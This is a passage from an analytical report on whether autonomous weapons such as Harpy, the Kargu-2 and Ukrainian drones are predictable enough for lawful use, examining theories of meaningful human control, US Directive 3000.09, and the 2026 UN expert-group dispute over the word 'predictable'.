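The radar-hunting munition in the earlier examples could have been something close to Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s. Troops launch Harpy from the ground into a target area, where it can circle for up to nine hours and dive onto any air-defence radar it detects. Its maker calls it "an autonomous weapon", according to an article by James Vincent of The Verge reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study on an ICRC website.

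The munition's user knows what kind of signal will trigger it, where it will operate and for how long at most. Few civilian objects give off such a signal. Kallenborn told Vincent that a child walking down the street does not carry a high-powered radar in a backpack. The munition also destroys itself when it strikes, so one launch can cause at most one wrong strike.

The munition's ability to wait for up to nine hours is its weak point under this test. Vincent explains that troops often switch off their radars to avoid attack, so a munition that can wait is useful. But the longer it waits, the more outdated the commander's information becomes. A munition launched at dawn may strike in mid-afternoon, after a mobile radar has moved from an empty hill to a village.

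Few mistakes by Harpy have been publicly reported. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, listed a Harpy among the weapons transferred to forces of the Government of National Accord in 2020, but that entry doesn't show what the weapon struck. The small number of reports may mean that Harpy makes few mistakes, or that nobody outside the armed forces learns of them.

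Harpy passes the test for a short search over a front line where the user has identified the civilian transmitters. Whether it would pass for a full nine-hour search over an area with towns and an airport is doubtful, because of the length and location of the search rather than the software.

### What happened with the Kargu-2 in Libya?

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and can either follow an operator's commands or steer itself by machine vision. It became famous in 2021, when news stories suggested it had been the first robot to find and attack people on its own.

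The UN Panel's report contains less than that. In an ambiguous sentence, the Panel wrote that drones, or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, hunted down retreating fighters during an offensive that the Government of National Accord began in March 2020 against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without a data link to an operator. It also found that Turkey had violated the arms embargo by sending the Kargu-2 to Libya.

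The Panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 attacked anyone without an operator's command, that the data link was off in any particular strike, or that a Kargu-2 killed anybody. The Panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers to the Pantsir air defence systems of Haftar's forces, although Vincent quoted it as if it described the troops. Jack McDonald of King's College London told Vincent that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles took part in the same fighting, which makes it hard to trace any death to one weapon.

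The Panel's sources for its account of the fighting included confidential military sources, UN mission reports, think-tank publications and comments on social media. Turkey had not given the Panel detailed answers about arms supplies. STM, the manufacturer, advertised machine-learning software that could act against targets such as a "vehicle, person etc.", but later denied that the drone could strike autonomously, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. Both statements may be unreliable, since a company has reason to exaggerate in a brochure and to play down a product's abilities after a scandal.

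The Kargu-2 attacks in Libya can't be judged against the test because nobody has published what the users knew or which mode they chose. If an operator picked each target, the Kargu-2 was not acting as an autonomous weapon. If soldiers launched it to find people or vehicles by itself along a road where convoys were retreating, it would very probably fail the test. Its users would not have known which features its software relied on, and civilians could have been using the same road. The ICRC's separate proposed ban on targeting people would also apply if the weapon targeted people.

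### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

Most of the weapon autonomy documented in Ukraine begins after a person has chosen the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described to Business Insider how this works. The operator marks a target on the camera image, and the drone's software keeps tracking it. If Russian jamming or a steep dive cuts the link to the operator, the drone continues to the same target. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relayed the Business Insider report in August 2026.

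This "target lock" falls outside the ICRC's definition because a person has chosen the target. It also passes the test easily, because the operator knows what the drone is meant to hit and roughly when. The software may still lose the target and fix on something similar nearby, and an operator without a link cannot call off the attack if a civilian appears.

Target lock may even make effects easier to foresee. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which found that target lock raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. At a hit rate of 15%, an army can expect nearly six misses for every hit, and each miss lands somewhere nobody chose. At 75%, it can expect one miss for every three hits. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian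 soldiers and manufacturers, who have reasons to praise the technology, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, which it said hit 41 aircraft, went further. By Ukraine's account, some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads armed themselves when they detected a target. If that is right, the software made part of the final selection, but the selection was among parked military aircraft on enemy bases, within a short flight. That use passes the test because the planners could know beforehand what kinds of object the drones would find.

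The hardest Ukrainian case is the 2024 attack near Bakhmut that the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy disclosed. He said the ten drones had no communications link and sent back no video. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* adds that operators had to fly other drones into the area afterwards to learn that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

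The attack passes the test only if the users had good evidence before launch that only lawful targets were present and that this would stay true until the drones had finished. Finding only military victims afterward does not show that the forecast was sound.

UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that fully autonomous weapons have killed soldiers, and he works in the industry that builds them. Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets at the final stage. In its 2025 study, CSIS found no weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield that find, select and attack targets by themselves. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, says in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that autonomous weapons "are now being deployed" there. These accounts could all be honest if the Bakhmut attack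 was a rare trial, and if the campaigners either count weapons that CSIS does not or mean weapons that arrived after its study.

### What separates the easy cases from the hard ones

| Weapon | What triggers a strike | How long it may wait | What else might trigger it | Evidence of autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | A person's weight | Years | Any civilian | Not in dispute | Fails |
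| Phalanx at sea | Fast object closing on the ship | Hours on watch, seconds to fire | Friendly aircraft, chaff | Not in dispute | Passes |
| Patriot, Iraq 2003 | Track classified as a missile | Weeks on watch, about a minute to fire | Thousands of friendly flights | Unclear; full report classified | Failed as used |
| Harpy | Radar emissions | Up to nine hours | Similar civilian radars | Maker's description | Passes for short searches of known areas |
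| Kargu-2, Libya 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly civilian traffic | UN Panel's report; maker's denial | None possible |
| Ukrainian target lock | Object an operator has marked | Short final approach | Similar objects nearby | Soldiers and makers | Passes; not autonomous as the ICRC defines it |
| Ukrainian drones near Bakhmut, 2024 | Anything the drones recognised | One flight | Anyone in the area | One drone maker | Fails without proof that only lawful targets were there |

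Whether a weapon already in use passes the test depends largely on the type of target. A user can decide before launch whether a missile or an air-defence radar is a military objective. For a truck or a person, someone has to decide again at the moment of the strike, when the user of an autonomous weapon may not be watching.

Setting and time matter because they determine how long the user's knowledge stays true. The open sea changes little in ten minutes, and a parked bomber is unlikely to leave its base while a drone flies the last kilometre, but a town changes constantly. Harpy can fly for nine hours, which is a long time for a commander to rely on what was known at launch. A mine that stays live for 20 years is active for about 175,000 hours, and in that time the war may end and the minefield may become a pasture.

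Where no civilians or civilian objects are present, the other differences matter much less legally. But the user also needs to know about anything else nearby that the weapon might confuse with its target, and how many such things there are. Patriot was aimed at missiles, with about a minute between detection and launch, and it still killed three people because the sky was full of friendly aircraft that it could mistake for missiles.

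The sophistication of a weapon's software is a poor guide to whether it passes the test. The mine has no software and fails, while a Ukrainian drone with machine vision passes because a person has already chosen the target. Software matters most when the weapon has to find a person or an ordinary vehicle unaided, because the user then has to know what the software will classify as a soldier or an army truck.

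The evidence is also weakest in those cases. Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like" one flown by hand, so neither a witness nor a video can establish which it was. The drone's settings and records could, but its users and maker control them, and the explosion may destroy them.

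## Does predictability give people meaningful control?

The predictability test concerns what users of an autonomous weapon can foresee. Diplomats and campaigners more often ask whether people stay in control of the weapon, and since 2013 many have called for "meaningful human control". Being able to predict something is not the same as controlling it. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot delay it, and a rider may control a nervous horse without knowing what it will do next.

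### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful control" comes from *Killer Robots*, a policy paper that the British campaign group Article 36 published in April 2013. The UK government had just assured parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. But the defence ministry had written in its doctrine that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensor data without human approval, and that this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of IHL. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, so "human control" in this minimal sense would not rule out any weapon. It asked for meaningful control over individual attacks.

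The group set out three minimum requirements. Operators and planners need enough information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission and the effects the attack will have there. A person has to start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the outcome.

This list did not include predictable technology, although nobody can supply information about an attack's effects without some way to predict them. Article 36, which coined the phrase "meaningful human control", added it in 2016, when a background paper by its managing partner, Richard Moyes, put predictable, reliable and transparent technology among the key elements of the concept. The paper treated predictability as one part of control, alongside accurate information, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene,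 and accountability.

In 2013 the British minister Lord Astor accepted less than full predictability, telling the House of Lords that the results of artificial intelligence "might not be fully predictable at a very detailed level". In the next sentence he assured the House that weapons would always be under human control.

As the phrase spread, people often dropped the words "individual attacks". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* lists some of the resulting readings, such as control over weapon systems or over their critical functions. A general who can recall a fleet of drones by radio controls the fleet, but may know nothing about the strike one of them is about to make. Article 36 accepted that a single attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that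 each need someone's timely attention.

In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount to more than following a computer's instruction to press a button. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argued that the phrase "meaningful human control" had a "constructive ambiguity" that let states talk without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins. They thought much of its content still had to be defined.

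### Three kinds of control

The most practical attempt to spell out meaningful control is *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI. Under its legal standard, users need enough control to be reasonably certain of an attack's effects and to limit those effects as IHL requires. The report groups the practical measures into controls on the weapon's parameters of use, controls on the environment, and controls through human–machine interaction. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina expands the last group to include steps to ensure that the weapon functions predictably and transparently.

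Most of these measures apply before launch, and only a few let a person step in afterwards. The ICRC and SIPRI did not themselves sort the measures by how they work.

| Measure | Kind of control | Makes effects easier to foresee? | Lets a person step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting target types and tasks | Parameters of use | Yes | No |
| Limiting time and area | Parameters of use | Yes | No |
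| Constraining effects, for example with a smaller warhead | Parameters of use | Partly, by capping the harm from any one strike | No |
| Automatic fail-safe, such as a timer that disarms the weapon | Parameters of use | Yes | No |
| Deactivation by an operator | Parameters of use | No | Yes, while the link works |
| Keeping civilians out | Environment | Yes, as regards harm to civilians | No |
| Supervision and intervention | Human–machine interaction | Only moments ahead | Yes, if there is time |
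| Predictable and transparent functioning | Human–machine interaction | Yes | No, but it helps an operator notice that something is wrong |

Keeping civilians out of an area is the clearest example of compensating for a weapon's unpredictability without reducing it, but this works only while the area stays evacuated.

Intervention can make up for a great deal of bad prediction. The munition that wrongly attacks 10% of the civilian vehicles it passes has an 88% chance of at least one wrong attack among 20 vehicles. If it shows each intended strike to an operator who stops nine out of ten of the wrong ones, the chance falls to about 18%, the same as if the software wrongly attacked only 1% of civilian vehicles. But if the operator has learned to trust the software, as the Patriot crews had, and stops only one wrong strike in ten, the chance is still about 85%. The benefit depends almost entirely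 on the operator's attention and how much time they have.

Some weapons cannot be called off after launch. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the drone carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. If they are right, nobody could have called it off, and only limits that its users set before launch could have protected the civilians.

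### Tracking and tracing

A list of measures does not explain why those measures give people control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) looks for an explanation in the philosophy of free will, starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on when people are responsible for their actions. On that theory, people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees that a stranger outside needs help, but cannot leave the house, is not responding to reasons in the way the theory requires. Someone acting after brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that is not their own.

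Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and they turn the theory into two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts those reasons depend on. They borrowed the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For a munition that hunts tanks, tracking means that it attacks when the object is a tank, would not have attacked had the object been a bus, and would make the same distinction in rain, mud or an unfamiliar valley.

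Their example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers by relying on the snow behind most of the wolves rather than on the animals, much as a tank detector might rely on mud.

They also describe a British ship's defences in the Falklands War mistaking an Argentine Exocet for a friendly missile because allies used the same model. The gun system they name entered British service only after that war, so the case is better treated as an illustration than as history. It still shows what tracking requires, since the commander's reason for firing is that a missile is hostile, and a missile's make is only a rough sign of that.

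Tracking is a fairly loose condition. It allows probabilistic software, as long as someone sets a reasonable threshold for how reliably it must respond to reasons. Those reasons can belong to designers or lawmakers as well as to the operator, and a system can track them while serving a bad cause. People may also disagree about which moral reasons are relevant, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions on whether the same weapon meets the condition.

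The second condition, tracing, requires that people can always trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and use. That person must have been able to understand what the system could do and to accept responsibility for it. Drunk drivers cannot control their cars when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. Airline pilots who rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system likewise have a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must not make such checks impossible, which is a reason to object to weapons whose software nobody can examine.

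Responsibility is easy to trace when one person knows the situation and makes the decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement in one place, so Ramos authorised fire, which wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told the commander who had made the decision. The weapons were predictable and a human decided to fire, but Ramos was wrong about who was there.

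### Predictable weapons that fail, and unpredictable ones that pass

In Nozick's terms, a weapon is predictable when the user's forecast changes with what the weapon will do, and it tracks people's reasons when what it does changes with those reasons. A weapon can meet either condition without meeting the other.

The gun that fires at every human-sized source of heat is highly predictable, but it does not respond to reasons. It keeps firing at a soldier who raises both hands, even though surrender is a compelling reason to stop. Its user can partly make up for this by installing it only where nobody could surrender or wander in, because the user's choice of place is part of the system and responds to reasons. But once the gun is switched on, it cannot respond to new reasons.

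A weapon that is predictable to its engineers can also fail the tracing condition. Suppose a contractor finds that a munition attacks one tractor in ten, and an acquisition office files the result without telling the commander, who launches the munition over farmland. Responsibility may trace back to the acquisition office if anyone there understood the figure. If nobody had the job of passing the figure on, responsibility may not trace back to anyone. This happens much less often when the weapon is predictable to the user, because the same person then has the knowledge and makes the decision.

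Unpredictable weapons can meet the tracing condition fairly easily. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. Likewise, a commander who launches a munition knowing that nobody can foresee its targets has chosen that uncertainty and answers for the result. A court can then hold the commander responsible, but the victims were no better protected. Responsibility is harder to establish when the commander had no way of discovering how unpredictable the munition was, because the knowledge that criminal responsibility usually requires is missing.

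It is harder for weapons with opaque software to meet the tracking condition, which requires a weapon to respond to reasons. A drone with such software can meet it by waiting for a person to approve each strike, since the operator will refuse when a bus appears, but then the drone is no longer an autonomous weapon. A munition might also, to everyone's surprise, hold its fire for good reasons in situations its user never thought of. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the response to reasons to be demonstrable and verifiable. Someone must therefore be able to foresee that the munition will respond to reasons, even if nobody can foresee each act, and engineers would have to show this with trials in more kinds of situation than they can usually stage.

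### Judgment instead of control

The United States uses a different standard. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's stated aim was to minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements".

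Garamone (2023) wrote in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official news article, that the January 2023 revision left the core of the directive unchanged. The 2023 version requires a good deal of predictability, though under other names. Tests must show that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies, also lists a requirement that humans be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways.

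There are good reasons to prefer the standard of appropriate human judgment. What is "appropriate" can vary with the weapon, whereas a uniform rule may forbid something sensible. Some scholars hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles could not meet that requirement, even though a captain who switches it on in empty waters has exercised sound judgment. Requiring judgment is also closer to what IHL demands of commanders, who must weigh harm against advantage but need not steer a missile by hand. The United States pointed out in a 2018 working paper for the GGE that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still approve its strikes by reflex, without exercising judgment. The Pentagon adds that the standard leaves blame where it belongs, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that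 responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

Ramos's article gives the standard some support from experience. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat, where a figure in a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to fire. A standard that varies with the setting can account for this difference. Ramos also concedes that software flagging contradictions might have prevented the 2009 mistake, and objects only to letting a machine make the final decision.

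The word "appropriate" is weak because it sets no minimum. The department that uses the weapon decides what is appropriate, and outsiders can rarely check. In November 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said there must be "appropriate human judgment at every level", Hindustan Times reported in *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*. He declined to comment on a strike in Iran that February in which American forces mistook a girls' school for a military target and killed more than 100 people. The military had used an AI targeting system in planning the strike. The United States has not released its investigation, so the public cannot know how much judgment anyone exercised, or on what information.

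The standard is also easier to change than a treaty. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. A week after the signing, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter what would offset the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, but in early December 2026 the 2023 version was still the latest one published.

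The memorandum gives some idea of what the revision may say. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term, but does not mention predictability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is control by intervention. Steerability, defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, resembles tracking. Neither definition requires the user to predict before launch what the system will do.

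People can control a system by stepping in only if someone is watching it. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon projects that use AI for tasks such as identifying targets. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so monitoring may still be added.

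In the UN talks, the two standards have partly merged: the phrase in the 2026 text is "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

### Necessary but not sufficient?

People who accept that control matters often treat predictability as necessary for control but not sufficient. It is necessary, the argument goes, because controlling an outcome means choosing it over the alternatives, and nobody can choose effects they cannot foresee. In 2021 the ICRC described the difficulty of anticipating and limiting a weapon's effects as a "loss of human control and judgement".

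The best objection to the idea that control requires prediction is that people often control unpredictable things by watching and correcting them, as a rider does with a nervous horse. An operator with a live video link could do the same with a drone whose next move nobody can forecast. If so, the chance to intervene can replace prediction.

An operator's ability to stop an attack can replace most of the need for prediction, but not all of it. If the operator needs six seconds to recognise a bus and send the order to stop, they must know at least six seconds ahead what the drone is about to attack, and they must be able to count on it to obey. The user therefore has to foresee what the weapon will do until the next moment at which somebody could change the outcome. With a working link, that may be a few seconds. For a radar-hunting munition that nobody can recall, it may be nine hours, and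 for an unfenced mine it is years. If jamming cuts the link, the period the user must foresee can grow from seconds to the rest of the flight. A drone that breaks off its attack when it loses the link avoids this problem, but armies fit autonomy to drones largely so that they can continue without a link.

Predictability is arguably not sufficient for meaningful control, because a person can foresee an attack but be unable to do anything about it. An operator who has a few seconds to approve each strike on a list may know exactly what the weapon will hit but have no time to consider whether it should.

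The strongest reply compares autonomous weapons to artillery. A gunner cannot call back a shell or change its course in flight for any reason. Yet few people would deny that the gunner controls the attack, because the gunner could foresee where the shell would land and chose to fire. Requiring more than foresight and choice for autonomous weapons looks like a double standard.

Predictability is enough for meaningful control when the user's forecast is as complete as a gunner's, with a known target, known surroundings and an impact within about a minute. A ship's gun firing at missiles on the open sea comes close enough to meeting these conditions. When a weapon searches a valley for four hours, the user can forecast only the kinds of target it will attack, and cannot foresee a bus that sets out after the launch. The user then also needs a way to stop the weapon or keep buses out of the valley.

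The comparison with artillery relies on the gunner's choice as well as foresight. A conscript forced at gunpoint to launch a munition may foresee the same strikes as the commander who planned the mission, but only the commander chose them.

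## Why did the UN experts' 2026 text leave the word predictable out?

The GGE adopts its texts by consensus, so any of the CCW's 128 parties can keep a word out. In the last week of the 2026 talks, China asked the group to delete "predictable", the United States and Israel preferred to delete the whole subparagraph containing it, and Russia would not accept the term without a definition. Many more governments wanted to keep the word, but most of them wanted an agreed text even more. The word was still in the draft of Thursday 3 September 2026 but was missing from the report the group adopted the following night.

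### From engineers' term to proposed rule

The CCW's parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE took over in 2017. Delegates at first used "predictability" as engineers do, to mean a property that machines have in varying degrees. In its 2019 report, the GGE listed predictability with reliability, explainability and self-adaptation as possible characteristics of the weapons under discussion.

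In the same year the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, and that states should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring the weapons. None of them requires a weapon to be predictable. In its 2019 report, the group did ask states to consider the risks of "unintended engagements" and "loss of control of the system" while designing, testing and deploying these weapons. Unpredictable weapons can cause both, so the group had agreed on the danger without setting a standard for predictability.

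Some states wanted a predictability standard, and Liivoja found that the GGE repeatedly considered requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable". Neither the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) nor its 2023 report contained such a rule. The 2023 report committed states to comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). It also advised them to limit, when necessary, the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. These limits resemble those the ICRC proposed in 2021, and they make a weapon's effects easier to foresee. By 2023 the group had therefore accepted several ways to make weapons more predictable, but not a duty to do so.

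Other UN bodies were pressing the group to go faster. The General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they do not bind governments. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4 for Resolution 78/241, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. A year later it voted 166 to 3 for Resolution 79/62, which set up consultations in New York. The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, briefed those consultations on the group's new mandate, its first to run for three years. The parties had asked the group to report by the end of 2026 and preferably to finish by the end of 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

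The Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. They renewed the call on 25 August 2026, six days before the GGE's last session opened. According to the ICRC, they asked states to set limits "before these weapons proliferated beyond control" and named the CCW's Review Conference in November as the clearest path to treaty negotiations.

### The drafts compared

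In den Bosch proposed the rolling text during the group's second session of 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a version dated 26 November 2024 and several revisions from 2025. In September 2025, 39 parties and three observer states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, in the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Brazil read out. The 39 included France, Germany and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Türkiye or the United Kingdom.

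The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, did not contain the word "predictable". Three of its provisions covered similar ground:

- it prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL";
- it asked states to ensure that the people responsible for using a weapon can "adequately" anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting its targets, duration, area and number of engagements;
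- it asked states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.

The third provision covers weapons that change their own targeting during use, one of the two kinds that worried the ICRC in 2021. It does not cover the other kind, whose software is fixed but opaque.

At an online consultation in January 2026, observers pointed out that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability was no longer in the text, according to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In March, Stop Killer Robots asked the group to restore those terms, along with explainability, in a statement published as *Box IV* (2026).

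The four terms were back in the draft report of 7 July, which asked states to ensure that a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets in an "adequately predictable and reliable" way. They had probably returned in the rolling text of 5 June, since the chair said in September that delegates had had the text since that date.

In August the chair suggested two changes to this subparagraph. The first removed "adequately", because some delegations found it ambiguous. The second extended the requirement to cover the weapon's effects as well as its operation, because the chair thought earlier versions had wrongly left effects out. The changes made the text tidier, but they also made the requirement stricter and broader just before the final session. Several states that could have accepted "adequately predictable" spent part of that session asking to restore "adequately".

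The chair tried again with a new draft on 3 September. It put "adequately" before "reliable" and moved "predictable", without a qualifier, to the second half of the sentence. It kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable".

| Text | "Predictable" | Foreseeing effects |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Absent | Bans use if effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" |
| 7 July 2026 (and probably 5 June) | "Adequately predictable and reliable" functions | Same ban |
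| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | Both functions and effects to be predictable, with no qualifier | Same ban |
| 3 September 2026 | Present, with no qualifier | Same ban |
| Adopted report | Absent | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and "anticipated effects" |

### The objections

The best public record of the final week is a set of automatic transcripts, which contain some obvious mishearings. The most useful transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), covers the morning of Wednesday 2 September, when both sides gave their reasons at length.

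Türkiye objected that the text used "predictable" without a qualifier. Its delegate said that "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems" and that, read literally, the text demanded a guarantee nobody could give for any complex system. Türkiye asked the group to put "adequately", "sufficiently" or "to the extent feasible" in front of the word, not to delete it. France, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom also asked for a qualifier. Norway replied that nobody reading the sentence in good faith would take it to require certainty, but was willing to consider the change. The group could easily have met this objection by restoring the qualifier from the July draft.

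Russia said it still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them in practice. It offered to help define them, either in the subparagraph or separately, but would not accept the terms without definitions. India was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable" with a suitable adverb. It had reservations only about "explainable" and "traceable", which it said were not IHL terms and had no common interpretation. The United Arab Emirates supported an appropriate level of predictability but did not want the group to treat undefined concepts as absolute technical requirements.

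The complaint about definitions has some merit, since Liivoja makes a similar one and UNIDIR recommended a common vocabulary in 2020. But the GGE had been discussing these words since at least 2019, which weakens the complaint. On Thursday, a delegate from Nottingham University also proposed a definition for each of the four terms. The delegate defined predictability as "reliably anticipating outputs, behavior, and performance" under foreseeable conditions of use. That is a reasonable start, but it doesn't specify who must anticipate them.

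China proposed deleting "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable". Its delegate argued that states' circumstances and military contexts differ, and that the group should avoid "interfering in their domestic affairs". But this argument applies equally to "reliable", which China left in place, and to any rule about how states build weapons. Ireland pointed out that the CCW's amended protocol on mines already contains technical design specifications that go beyond general IHL.

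The US delegate objected that IHL regulates attacks and contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon system. The United States therefore wanted to tie each recommended measure to an existing rule such as distinction or proportionality. It proposed replacing the subparagraph with a sentence asking states to ensure that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, and can use it in compliance with the IHL rules on attack. The American wording called for testing a weapon's "reliability" and omitted predictability, although the Pentagon's own directive requires tests to show that weapons function as anticipated against an adapting enemy. The United States seems to object less to testing for predictability than to an international text that prescribes it.

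Israel worried that requiring predictable effects would imply more certainty than IHL demands. On Wednesday it was still willing to accept a requirement that weapons operate in a "sufficiently predictable and reliable manner", as long as this did not cover their effects. On Thursday it backed the American preference for deleting the subparagraph.

### The case for keeping it

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the four words. The chair's text required a person to decide, on the basis of a weapon's anticipated effects, whether using it would comply with IHL. Pakistan argued that people can do this only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability), and that the judgement is meaningful only if the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). The text also required states to hold individuals accountable and to investigate possible violations after an attack, and investigators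 need traceability and explainability to do so. On this account, each word serves a separate purpose, and together they are the "load-bearing connection" between the parts of the text on human judgement and the parts on accountability.

Brazil derived predictability and reliability directly from the IHL requirement to anticipate and limit the effects of weapons. The ICRC called the four terms "bridging concepts" that help users comply with the law. Switzerland asked how anyone could assess collateral damage without being able to predict what a system would do.

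Ukraine also wanted to keep "predictable" and "reliable". Its delegate argued that any responsible user or commander must want a system with these qualities, and that the subparagraph therefore reflected "ordinary common sense". Ukraine is fighting a war in which both sides are adding autonomy to their drones, so if the word "predictable" threatened to deprive armies of useful weapons, Ukraine would have had as much reason as anyone to oppose it.

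Supporters also disagreed with the United States about what the text was for. Ireland's delegate said that "IHL is a floor, not a ceiling", and Austria thought the group should clarify and develop how the law applies to autonomous weapons as well as restate it. Norway noted that the subparagraph began with "should", so it did not create an obligation. The group would have had little reason to spend 30 days of formal meetings on the text if it could only restate existing law.

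The states defending these words were firmer about some than others. When the 3 September draft dropped "explainable", Chile, Pakistan, Peru and Austria regretted it, but none refused to continue. Panama did not want to reinstate it. Ireland said it mostly wanted the concepts to stay "in some capacity" so that later negotiators could carry them forward.

### The last two days

On Thursday afternoon the group went through the chair's new draft paragraph by paragraph. According to the UN transcript, the United States said it would prefer to delete the subparagraph and that keeping its concepts would take "quite a bit more work". Israel agreed. Türkiye again asked for a qualifier before "predictable". Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru defended the word, and several of them said they could accept a qualifier. With six delegations still waiting to speak, the chair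 asked whether anyone had "a magic solution" and, hearing none, set the paragraph aside.

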